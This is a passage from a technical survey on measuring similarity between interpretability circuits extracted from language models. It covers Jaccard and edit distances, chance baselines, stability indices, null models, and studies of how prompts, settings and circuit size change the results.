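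The user chooses how much each kind of change adds to the distance. Computing the distance exactly can take exponential time, because the program may have to try every way of matching one graph's nodes with the other's. *GRAIL* (2025), which uses a language model to write programs that approximate the distance, gives about ten nodes as the practical limit on graph size when computing exact sequences of changes for training data.

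The difficulty disappears when both graphs have the same named nodes, as circuits from one network do, because the matching is then fixed and only edges can differ. For this case, *GraphCogent* (2025) adds the number of edges to insert to the number to delete. This is the Robinson-Foulds count with edges in place of splits. Turning the 12-edge circuit into the 20-edge circuit takes 3 deletions and 11 insertions, so the distance is 14.

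Graph edit distance adds information only when it allows one head to be substituted for another. In the H and H′ example, turning one circuit into the other by deleting and inserting edges takes 10 changes. If replacing a head counts as one change and moving its edges adds none, the distance is 1. If the comparison ignores names, the two circuits are the same graph and the distance is 0. The distance therefore depends on how the researcher decides in advance to count replacements.

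Mechanistic Validity's *B06 — Template Distance*, an online description of a circuit-comparison tool, proposes graph edit distance for measuring whether related tasks share circuit structure, but reports no results. It divides the distance by the total number of nodes and edges in both circuits, and gives 0.5 as the value for circuits with nothing in common. That value is correct only if replacing one component or edge with another counts as a single change. If a replacement counts as a deletion plus an insertion, completely different circuits score 1, so anyone using the measure would first have to decide how to count replacements.

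The nearest published application is *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024), which turns the attention of individual heads into graphs and measures their edit distance from graphs of the program code that the model is reading. It does not compare circuits. The two graphs have the same nodes, so there too the distance is the number of added and deleted edges.

### Choosing a distance

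The right distance depends on the claim it has to support. The table gives the result of each comparison for the two example circuits, which are identical except that one contains H and the other contains H′.

| Question about two circuits | Comparison | Result for H and H′ | Use on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both extractions select the same connections? | Edge Jaccard | 5/15 = 0.33 | Common |
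| Did they select the same components? | Node Jaccard | 6/8 = 0.75 | Common |
| Does one circuit lie inside the other? | Shared edges as a fraction of the smaller circuit | 5/10 = 0.50 | Some, mostly with nodes |
| Do the most important edges agree? | Weighted Jaccard distance | Depends on the scores | Lei and colleagues |
| Do differing edges lie in similar places? | Optimal transport | $c/2$ | Lei and colleagues |
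| Does information take the same complete routes? | Path Jaccard | 1/13 = 0.08 | Apparently none |
| How many components would have to be exchanged? | Edit distance with replacement | 1 | Proposed only |
| Do the circuits have the same shape, whatever the components? | Edit distance without names | 0 | Apparently none |

For repeated extractions from one network, edge and node Jaccard together are a sensible start. Both take almost no compute. If node overlap is high but edge overlap is low, the extractions contain mostly the same components but differ in the connections between them. A weighted score also helps when many edges lie close to the cut-off, since it shows whether the extractions differ only in edges that hardly matter.

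If a study claims that different heads play the same role, a score based on head names will understate the similarity, so the researcher has to justify some other way of matching heads. Heads in models from separate training runs always have to be matched this way, because a head's position may not indicate its role. Ignoring names completely can overstate the similarity, because small circuits can have the same shape by coincidence.

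Whether any of these numbers is high or low depends on how much overlap to expect by chance. Two ten-edge circuits drawn at random from the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small would almost never share five edges, but two random circuits that each contain half the graph would have a Jaccard index of about 0.33.

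## How circuit size changes the similarity score

Circuit size alone can make a Jaccard index high or low. Large circuits share more edges by chance, and circuits of unequal size can't reach a score of 1 even if one contains the other. Both effects follow from the sizes of the circuits and the graph, so a researcher can calculate them before interpreting a score.

### Overlap by chance

Take a graph with $N$ edges and draw two circuits from it at random, each with $k$ edges. Any edge of one circuit has a probability of $k/N$ of also being in the other, so the two share $k^2/N$ edges on average. Together they contain about $2k - k^2/N$ different edges. Dividing the shared edges by this total gives the chance baseline:

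$$J_0 \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. For GPT-2 small, with $N = 32{,}491$, it gives these values:

| Edges in each circuit | Share of the graph | Expected shared edges | Chance baseline $J_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 0.003 |
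| 500 | 1.5% | 7.7 | 0.008 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 123 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 31% | 3,078 | 0.18 |

Fewer than 1% of random pairs of 200-edge circuits share five or more edges. At this size, a Jaccard index of 0.05 means 19 shared edges, far more than expected by chance. For two 10,000-edge circuits, the same score would be far below chance.

If the circuits have different sizes $a$ and $b$, the expected number of shared edges is $ab/N$. For the 12-edge and 20-edge circuits from Méloux and colleagues, the expected number is 0.007, and the actual number is 9.

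### The ceiling for unequal sizes

Two circuits can't share more edges than the smaller one has. If $a \le b$, the score is highest when the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. They then share $a$ edges, and their union has $b$:

$$J_{\max} = \frac{a}{b}.$$

A 100-edge circuit inside a 400-edge circuit has a similarity score of only 0.25. Two researchers with identical EAP scores will get this result if one keeps the top 100 edges and the other keeps the top 400.

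Containment, which Makou and colleagues measured in both directions, shows nesting directly:

$$C(A \text{ in } B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

In the nested example, containment is 1 in one direction and 0.25 in the other. If the circuits disagreed, containment would be low in both directions. For the 12-edge and 20-edge circuits, containment is 0.75 and 0.45, while the Jaccard index is 0.39, where the maximum for circuits of these sizes is 0.60. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic and check it, uses the Jaccard index alongside the higher containment value, which it calls "intersection over minimum".

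Containment also depends on chance: a circuit with $b$ edges contains, on average, a fraction $b/N$ of a random circuit's edges. In GPT-2 small, this is 0.6% for a 200-edge circuit, 31% for a 10,000-edge circuit, and 100% for the full graph. High containment in a very large circuit is therefore weak evidence of similarity.

### Why random trees almost never agree

Chance works very differently for evolutionary trees. Bryant and Steel (2008), in *Computing the Distribution of a Tree Metric*, worked out how many internal splits a random tree shares with a given one. Most splits divide the leaves into two sizeable groups, and a random tree hardly ever reproduces such a division exactly. The main exceptions are splits that separate just two neighbouring leaves, called a cherry, from all the others. In a random tree with $n$ leaves, any particular pair of leaves forms a cherry with probability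 $1/(2n-5)$. A tree with $c$ cherries therefore shares about $c/2n$ splits with a random tree. For large $n$, the number of shared splits $s$ follows a Poisson distribution with this mean:

$$P(s) \approx \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^s}{s!}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c}{2n}.$$

A large random tree has about $n/4$ cherries, so $\lambda$ is close to $1/8$ however large the tree is. About 88% of pairs of such trees share no internal split, 11% share one, and fewer than 1% share more, so nearly all pairs are at the maximum Robinson-Foulds distance or one step below it.

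The shape of a tree slightly affects the share of random trees at the maximum distance from it. Coons and Rusinko (2014) point out in *Combinatorics of k-Interval Cospeciation for Cophylogeny* that this share approaches 100% if the number of cherries stays fixed as the tree grows, as in the caterpillar tree, which always has two. For trees with as many cherries as possible, the share approaches 78%. The formula is less accurate for small trees. It predicts 91% for the 11-leaf caterpillar, for which Smith counted 86%.

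Smith recommends judging a tree distance against the value expected for random trees, which usually gives better context than the theoretical maximum. For the Robinson-Foulds distance the two are almost the same, but for circuits they can be far apart. If each circuit keeps a share $f = k/N$ of the edges, the chance baseline becomes

$$J_0 \approx \frac{f}{2-f},$$

and the size of the graph drops out. Random circuits that keep 10% of the edges have a Jaccard index of about 0.05 in a graph of any size, and those that keep 30% have one of about 0.18. Moving to a larger model therefore lowers the baseline only if circuits don't grow in proportion. With 200 edges per circuit, the baseline is 0.003 in GPT-2 small and about 0.001 in Gemma-2-2B, which has more than twice as many edges.

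### Correcting for chance

A corrected score subtracts the overlap expected by chance and rescales the result, so that identical sets score 1 and random sets average 0:

$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}.$$

Several such corrections come from work on feature selection, which means choosing the input variables that a statistical model should use. Feature selection has the same problem as circuit extraction, because a new sample of data often leads to a different choice. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, applied the correction to the number of shared items. For two sets of equal size $k$ that share $r$ items, the index is

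$$I_C = \frac{r - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

Suppose two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small share 100 edges, and two 10,000-edge circuits share 5,000. The Jaccard index is 0.33 for both pairs, but Kuncheva's index is 0.50 for the small circuits and 0.28 for the large ones.

Cohen's kappa also works for circuits of different sizes. It was designed to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. Mechanistic Validity's *F06 — Inter-Rater Reliability*, another page from the online toolkit that proposed graph edit distance, suggests using it for circuits, with every edge of the graph as an item and "in the circuit" and "not in the circuit" as the categories. Kappa is

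$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of edges on which the two extractions agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given the circuit sizes. On its own, $p_o$ is useless, because nearly every edge lies outside both circuits. The 12-edge and 20-edge circuits, for example, agree on 99.96% of edges. Writing kappa in terms of the circuit sizes gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - ab/N)}{a + b - 2ab/N}.$$

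When $a = b$, kappa equals Kuncheva's index. When both circuits are small compared with the graph, the $ab/N$ terms are negligible and kappa is approximately $2r/(a+b)$, the Dice coefficient. For circuits of a few hundred edges in GPT-2 small, kappa is therefore nearly the same as an ordinary overlap score.

Kappa doesn't remove the size ceiling either. Comparing the 100-edge circuit with the 400-edge circuit that contains it gives a kappa of just under 0.40. Under the guide on the Mechanistic Validity page, this score would suggest that two methods found substantially different circuits, though the page also recommends comparing circuits at matched sizes, which avoids the problem.

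Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extended the correction to any number of sets of any size. Suppose a researcher runs $M$ extractions, which contain $\bar{k}$ edges on average, and let $q_e$ be the share of them that include edge $e$. The stability of the extractions is then

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_e \frac{M}{M-1}\, q_e(1-q_e)}{\frac{\bar{k}}{N}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{k}}{N}\right)}.$$

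An edge adds nothing to the sum if it appears in every extraction or in none, and adds the most if it appears in half of them. The denominator is the value the numerator would have on average if the circuits were random.

Nogueira and colleagues list five properties that a stability measure should have, including a constant value for random selection and a maximum only when all sets are identical. None of the 15 earlier measures they examined had all five, and they prove that their own measure does. When all sets have the same size, their measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. They also give confidence intervals and a test of whether one method is more stable than another. Both require the runs to be independent repeats, such as extractions from fresh samples of prompts, so they don't apply to a set of hand-picked extraction settings.

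### Random circuits that are too random

Kuncheva's index, kappa and the stability measure all treat every set of a given size as equally likely. But extraction methods favour some parts of the network, whatever the task, so two circuits can easily overlap more than uniformly random ones just because both come from the parts the method favours.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the component circuits that EAP-IG found in the two Gemma-2 models it examined. Each model has 234 components, and only 26 of them are MLP blocks. Two random sets of 23 components, a tenth of the model, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. If both sets were drawn only from the 26 MLP blocks, the index would be about 0.79. The real circuits may not have exactly 23 components, but their overlap of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks is much less surprising against a baseline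 of 0.79.

A fairer null model, meaning the rule for drawing random circuits, gives them more in common with real ones. One option is to match layers and component types. The researcher sorts the edges into groups by where they start and end, and draws as many edges from each group as the real circuit has there. If group $g$ has $N_g$ edges, of which the two circuits contain $a_g$ and $b_g$, the expected number of shared edges is

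$$\sum_g \frac{a_g b_g}{N_g}.$$

If two 200-edge circuits both lie within the same group of 2,000 edges, they should share 20 edges by chance instead of about one, which raises the baseline similarity score from 0.003 to 0.05.

Another option is to keep each component's number of connections (its degree) but shuffle where those connections lead. This tests whether two circuits share particular connections or only the same highly connected components. Sheng and Fu used a related null when comparing an ordinary model with a 75%-sparse one. They drew heads with probability proportional to their number of edges, and the sets of up to ten heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.25. Sets of ten heads drawn uniformly from all 1,024 would average about 0.005.

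A null can also weight the draw by importance score, so that edges with higher scores are more likely to be drawn. Sheng and Fu tested this on groups of connections whose top-ten sets had a Jaccard index of 0.163. When they drew groups uniformly from those that had made any of the top-ten lists, the average was 0.126, and only 4% of simulations reached or exceeded the measured value. When they drew from the same groups in proportion to their scores in each model, the average rose to 0.155, and 32% of simulations did so. The overlap is therefore significant at the usual 5% level against the uniform null but not against the score-weighted one. At the other three sparsity levels, however, the measured overlap was above the score-weighted average, for example 0.326 against 0.186 when half the weights were zero.

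A closely matched null can remove the similarity that a study is looking for. If the same groups of connections score highly in two models, a score-weighted null will reproduce much of that agreement, and the study will treat it as chance. Failing to beat this null shows only that the top-ten lists agree no more than expected from the scores. The choice of null therefore depends on the claim. A layer-matched null is suitable for a claim about particular edges, but not for a claim that two tasks use the same layers.

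The similarity score also depends on how many candidates there are to choose from. When Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction on the same model, the top-ten groups had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, random draws from the candidate groups scored almost as high, at 0.75 to 0.77, so there must have been barely more than ten candidates. Comparing the order of the groups was more informative. Rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings and gives more weight to the top, was 0.86 to 0.88, against about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

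Sheng and Fu also compared ordinary and sparse models at two depths, before reinforcement learning. The average Jaccard index was about 0.14 for the eight-layer models and 0.41 for the four-layer models. The random baselines were about 0.15 and 0.39, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two depths.

### One task, 15,840 sets of choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the largest test of how extraction choices affect a circuit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who extracted a circuit from the same model with the same software would file compatible descriptions.

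The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation:

- the quantity that the extraction method scores (7 options)
- the form of ablation (7) and, for the five forms that use corrupted prompts, the kind of corruption (4)
- the metric for evaluating the circuit (4)
- the threshold that sets its size (3)
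- the prompt variant (2)
- the random seed that picks the prompts (5)

The forms of ablation and corruption give 22 combinations, which brings the full grid to 18,480 specifications (complete sets of choices). Mahale registered the grid, the analysis and the criteria for success before the main run. One of the seven scoring options crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim, such as "the behaviour depends mainly on a few edges in late layers".

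The circuits had little in common. Across all 28.6 million pairs, the mean Jaccard index was 0.14 and the median was 0.04, and only 1% of pairs scored above 0.8. Mahale notes that the mean is about 45 times the chance baseline for circuits of the median size, 200 edges, but that beating such a low baseline proves little.

Much of this lack of overlap comes from differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and we can use Mahale's counts for each size to calculate the highest possible Jaccard index for every pair. In just over half of the pairs, one circuit is at least 20 times as large as the other, so the index could not exceed 0.05 even if the larger circuit contained the whole of the smaller one. The highest possible index averages 0.29 over all pairs, about twice the measured mean. The median of 0.04 therefore doesn't show that analysts who agreed on a size would get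 nearly disjoint circuits. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, since circuits of the same size also agreed barely better than chance on which prompts they got right.

The claims were unstable too. Mahale's flip rate is the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of the $S$ specifications lead to claim $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{S(S-1)}.$$

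The flip rate was 73%, far above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. The most common claim, found in 41% of specifications, was that the behaviour depends on many edges, mainly in early layers. The next most common, found in 28%, was that it depends on a few edges, mainly in late layers.

Fixing a single choice reduced the flip rate only a little. It was still 59% with the evaluation metric fixed, and at least 70% with any other choice fixed. The seed made almost no difference. But comparing only circuits of the same size reduced the flip rate to 27%. It stayed at 27% when Mahale also removed size from the wording of the claim, so that only the layers could differ.

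The 27% is an average over very different sizes:

| Edges in circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, extracted circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
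| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Almost nine in ten of the same-size pairs are two 10-edge circuits or two 10,000-edge circuits. The average flip rate therefore mostly combines the 45% rate for 10-edge circuits with the 0% rate for 10,000-edge circuits, which all lead to the same claim. At every size up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. That range is a better guide than the average for researchers who work with circuits small enough to interpret.

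Pooling circuits of different sizes also reversed the comparison with random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, extracted circuits had a lower flip rate than random ones, 27% against 42%. With all sizes pooled, extracted circuits had a higher flip rate than random circuits of the same sizes, 73% against 68%. The pooled result is misleading because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP block, so it always leads to the same claim and looks perfectly stable. For the same reason, the table's low random flip rates from 500 to 2,000 edges don't show that random circuits are better. Mahale drew the random circuits uniformly from the whole graph, so even the equal-size result only shows that extraction beats an easy baseline.

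The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. The study also discarded specifications very unevenly across its four metrics. Comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed, lost 0.3% of its specifications, while the other three metrics lost between 63% and 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the intended 25%, and a different threshold rule could have changed the flip rate. The smallest third of the circuits also got only about half the prompts right, so few researchers would publish them as explanations of the task.

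### Comparing at matched sizes

The simplest remedy is to compare circuits with the same number of edges. EAP and EAP-IG make this easy, because the researcher can keep the top $k$ edges from each ranking. Removing disconnected components afterwards can make the sizes unequal again, so the sizes should match after this step. ACDC does not control size directly, so the researcher has to try several thresholds until the sizes are close.

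Matching circuit sizes can cause problems when one task needs more edges than the other. The circuit for the simpler task may include edges that do nothing, or the circuit for the harder task may be too small to work. In that case it makes sense to report a second comparison in which each circuit is just large enough to reach the same faithfulness, using containment in both directions instead of the Jaccard index.

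No single size is obviously right, so it is best to plot the similarity at several sizes. The plot should include a chance baseline at each size, because any overlap score reaches 1 once both circuits include the whole graph. It should also include the repeat similarity at each size, which is the overlap between circuits from repeated extractions under the same condition. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that in Gemma-3-12B, circuits extracted from two halves of the data for one rating task overlapped at least as much as circuits of the same size for different tasks.

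*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares the circuit for a task made up of two subtasks with a circuit built by merging the subtasks' circuits. The two share 69 of their top 100 edges, 259 of their top 500 and 470 of their top 1,000. The Jaccard index falls from 0.53 to 0.35 and then 0.31, even though larger circuits should overlap more by chance. The circuits therefore overlap most among their most important edges, which a comparison at only one of these sizes would not have shown.

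## Comparing circuits across prompts and extraction methods

Two circuits of the same size from the same network can share few edges. The difference must come from the prompts or the extraction procedure. Part of the difference is usually noise, which more prompts would reduce. The rest remains no matter how many prompts the researcher adds, either because the network handles some prompts through different edges or because the two methods measure different things.

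### From noisy scores to different edges

Méloux and colleagues traced how the instability builds up during extraction. Even exact patching scores vary from prompt to prompt, and EAP's gradient estimates are noisier. Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but the cut-off turns the remaining noise into differences in which edges the circuit includes.

Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 1.05, and only one of them can enter the circuit. Both scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$ across prompts. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge wins with probability

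$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\delta = 0.05$ is the difference in true scores, $n$ is the number of prompts and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 36% with 100 prompts, 13% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. An extraction with many edges near the cut-off runs many such contests at once. Pruning can make matters worse, because a head that loses its only incoming edge drops out of the circuit along with all its outgoing edges.

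### Redrawing the prompts

To see how much whole circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues extracted EAP-IG circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model has to end a range of years with a later year. They varied the prompts by bootstrap resampling (drawing prompts at random from the original set, with replacement), generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts.

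| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index, all tests | Mean Jaccard index, same five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges if their Jaccard index is 0.56, and about 89% if it is 0.80. The last column is needed because the first two means cover eight combinations of model and task, while the paraphrase mean covers only five. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts because they considered them too simple.

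The order of the rows is surprising because bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate collecting a new dataset, so the first two rows should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to prompt changes, but their error rates point to another explanation. On IOI, the circuits from the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and only 15% in the new-dataset experiment. Resampling alone can hardly produce such a gap, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the prompts they started from. The table therefore doesn't show that paraphrasing matters less than resampling.

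The results also vary a lot between models. On IOI, the bootstrap mean was 0.67 for GPT-2 small but 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models. The scores for GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around several values. This could mean the procedure alternates between a few distinct circuits, but a handful of borderline edges could have the same effect.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small is the only one of their eight combinations of task and model that passes, with a score of 1.00. With the default settings, that circuit appears to consist of a single edge. A circuit can thus pass a threshold on the raw Jaccard index because it is tiny, so the threshold should come with a circuit size and a minimum faithfulness. Counting how often each edge returns across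 the resamples gives more detail than one average for the whole circuit.

### Changing the settings

Even when the prompts are fixed, changing the extraction settings can produce circuits that share few edges. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations for each task and compared the results with the group's median circuit. For greater-than, the median circuit has 28 edges and comes from EAP-IG with mean ablation and summed scores. Switching from mean ablation to corrupted values gives 16 edges. The reported Jaccard index of 0.57 equals 16/28, so the smaller circuit is contained in the larger one. Making that switch and also taking the median over prompts instead of the sum gives 10 edges, only 3 of which are in the 28-edge circuit, and the index falls to 0.086.

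The change from sum to median therefore caused most of the difference. This makes sense, since an edge that matters greatly on a few prompts can have a large sum but a median near zero. Yet the two smaller circuits each disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts, and the 28-edge circuit disagreed on 19%, so the error rates give no reason to prefer one of them.

The IOI circuits overlap even less, but this result is less informative. A 9-edge circuit and the 6-edge median circuit share one edge, for a Jaccard index of 0.071. Every IOI circuit in this comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Two circuits that fail to reproduce the model's answers on most prompts can easily differ even if the model uses only one mechanism for the task.

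Most of these circuits are also very small. Across the three models, all but two of the 51 circuits in the settings comparison have fewer than 35 edges, so a single edge can change the score a lot. Two 6-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of 0.71. The two exceptions, with 117 and 448 edges, have very low scores partly because the median circuit they are compared with has only 7 edges. The larger one contains all 7, but its index is 0.016. Mahale's much larger grid of settings, with circuits of up to 10,000 edges, is better evidence that such disagreement also occurs in larger circuits.

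Some settings change what the extraction measures. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompts with random noise added to the model's representation of each token. They tried nine noise levels in GPT-2 small, and the circuits' similarity varied most at an intermediate level, about 0.2. Weak noise shows which edges carry small disturbances, while strong noise shows which ones matter when the input is badly damaged. Two circuits from different noise levels can therefore both be correct, and averaging them as if they were repeated measurements would be a mistake.

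Circuit overlap can depend more on the extraction method than on the task. A revised version of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used both EAP-IG and a second scoring method, RelP (relevance patching). The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while a single method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher who used EAP-IG for one task and RelP for another could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

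### A steadier way to score edges

Better scoring can remove some of the noise. Wu and colleagues identify a flaw in the way EAP-IG averages gradients between the corrupted and the clean input. It gives every step the same weight, even if an edge's signal moves a lot in one step and barely at all in the next. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the signal moves in that step:

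$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k),$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, $a^k$ is the signal at step $k$ and $g^k$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that signal. (A real signal has many components, whose scores are added up.)

An example from their proof shows how EAP-IG and CEAP differ. The output is the sum of two branches. In the first branch, the signal moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the gradient is 1 in the outer stages and 0 in the middle one. The branch therefore changes the output by $1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3$, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. In the second branch, the signal moves by 3 with a constant gradient of 1/3, so both methods correctly give 1. EAP-IG thus ranks the first branch higher, although the second has the larger effect.

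Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly when the output is a simple sum of them. Real networks combine signals in more complicated ways, so the researchers also tested CEAP on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, extracted a circuit from each subset, and compared all six pairs of circuits at a range of sizes. CEAP's circuits were at least as similar to one another as EAP-IG's, and often more similar.

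Stability alone is a poor goal, since a method that returned the same edges for every task would be perfectly stable. Wu and colleagues rule out this explanation for CEAP's stability by showing that its circuits are about as faithful as EAP-IG's, though not consistently more faithful. The improvement is therefore in how reliably CEAP selects edges, which still makes it useful for comparing circuits.

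### Noise or different circuits

Wu and colleagues ran this stability test separately for each prompt template, because pooling templates can make a real difference between them look like noise. Suppose a network uses 100 edges for template A and a different 100 for template B, all equally important. Extracting the top 100 edges from either template alone gives the same circuit every time. In an equal mixture of the two, all 200 edges have the same average score, so which 100 are selected depends on noise. Two such extractions share about 50 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. Using more prompts wouldn't make the extractions agree, and neither circuit would describe how the network handles A or B.

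Biologists face the same problem with gene trees. Two genes from the same apes may give different trees because of estimation error, which occurs when a gene is too short or has changed too little to show the branching order clearly. The genes may also have different histories. Some human genes are closer to the gorilla's version than to the chimpanzee's, because the common ancestors of the three species carried several versions of these genes, and the surviving versions don't follow the order in which the species split. Longer sequences reduce estimation error but don't remove the differences caused by history.

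For circuits, this suggests comparing the average similarity between circuits extracted from fresh samples of the same template's prompts with the average similarity between circuits from different templates, using the same circuit size and number of prompts. If both averages are low and rise together as prompts are added, the differences are mostly noise. If the within-template average approaches 1 while the between-template average stays low, the templates use different edges.

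Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small fits the second pattern, since Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates whose circuits hardly overlap. The high paraphrase score from Méloux and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they left out paraphrases of this task and averaged over whole datasets to get their circuits, which can hide differences between templates.

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when one prompt's circuit is used on another. One prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other was "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, which means about 164 shared edges, where chance would give about 17. The score was the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one:

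| Edges left active | "The senators like to watch…" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The borrowed circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt but made the model favour the wrong verb form on the second. An overlap ten times above chance therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit will transfer. We can't estimate how often such reversals happen from this single pair of prompts, which was chosen as a warning.

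From results like these, Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because endlessly many templates can express the task. For subject–verb agreement, however, their templates fell into only two groups, so two circuits might cover most of them. Testing more templates would show whether new ones join these groups or form others.

The analogy with gene trees is limited because a network's templates may not share an underlying circuit. All the gene trees of a group of species arose within one species history, and population genetics predicts how often they should disagree. No comparable theory predicts how much the circuits for different templates should differ. Researchers can group templates by similarity, but they can't assume that the groups are variations on one circuit.

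Training might push a network to use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues looked for this in small code models trained with most weights forced to zero. One task was to close a quotation with the matching quotation mark, and another was to tell apart the Python keywords `else` and `elif`. With circuits of about 5% of all edges, the mean Jaccard index between templates was 0.37 and 0.39 for the two tasks in an ordinary model. In models with sparse weights, it was 0.31 to 0.34 for quotation marks and 0.36 to 0.45 for keywords. Among the sparse models, the overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser. The overlap between the two tasks also rose, by about as much as the overlap between the quotation templates, so the circuits may overlap more only because sparser networks have fewer parts to use.

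### Reuse within a task and between tasks

High overlap between prompts of one task shows that the task has its own circuit only if it is clearly higher than the overlap between tasks. The May 2026 version of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both, using EAP on seven models and six tasks, from addition to science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it took the top $K$ percent of attention heads and MLP blocks as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. Components that appear in at least a share $P$ of the $n$ circuits form the shared set $S_P$, and reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to this set:

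$$R_P = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{|C_1 \cap S_P|}{|C_1|} + \dots + \frac{|C_n \cap S_P|}{|C_n|}\right).$$

With $K = 10\%$ and $P = 97\%$, reuse was between 40% and 70% for most combinations of task and model, so about half of a typical prompt's circuit consisted of components that were also in nearly all the other prompts' circuits. Setting these shared components to zero usually hurt accuracy more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP blocks, so their high scores were not just accidental.

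But circuits for different tasks also had much in common. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the Jaccard index between tasks was typically 0.46 to 0.89, against about 0.05 for random sets of that size. Zeroing another task's circuit often did as much damage as zeroing the task's own:

| Model and task | Accuracy lost without own circuit | Mean accuracy lost without another task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
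| Llama-3.2-3B, addition | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harder science questions | 41% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B (instruction-tuned), colour questions | 68% | 42% |

The addition result is limited evidence because accuracy that is already near zero can't fall much further. The test therefore can't distinguish two circuits that matter equally from two that are both large enough to break the model. Zeroing is also a drastic intervention, particularly for MLP blocks that every later layer relies on. Still, the Gemma result shows that the test can reveal some task-specific structure.

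The revised version of the study found the opposite pattern for circuits made of individual neurons. Few neurons recurred across the prompts of a task, but ablating a task's neuron circuit hurt that task more than the others, by 29 percentage points on average with EAP-IG and 27 with RelP. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of learned features behaved much like neuron circuits. It is therefore easier to show that two prompts use the same circuit when working with whole components, and that two tasks use different circuits when working with neurons. Researchers should choose between components, neurons and features before comparing circuits, and use other tasks as a control when claiming that a circuit is shared.

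### When the selection rule sets the score

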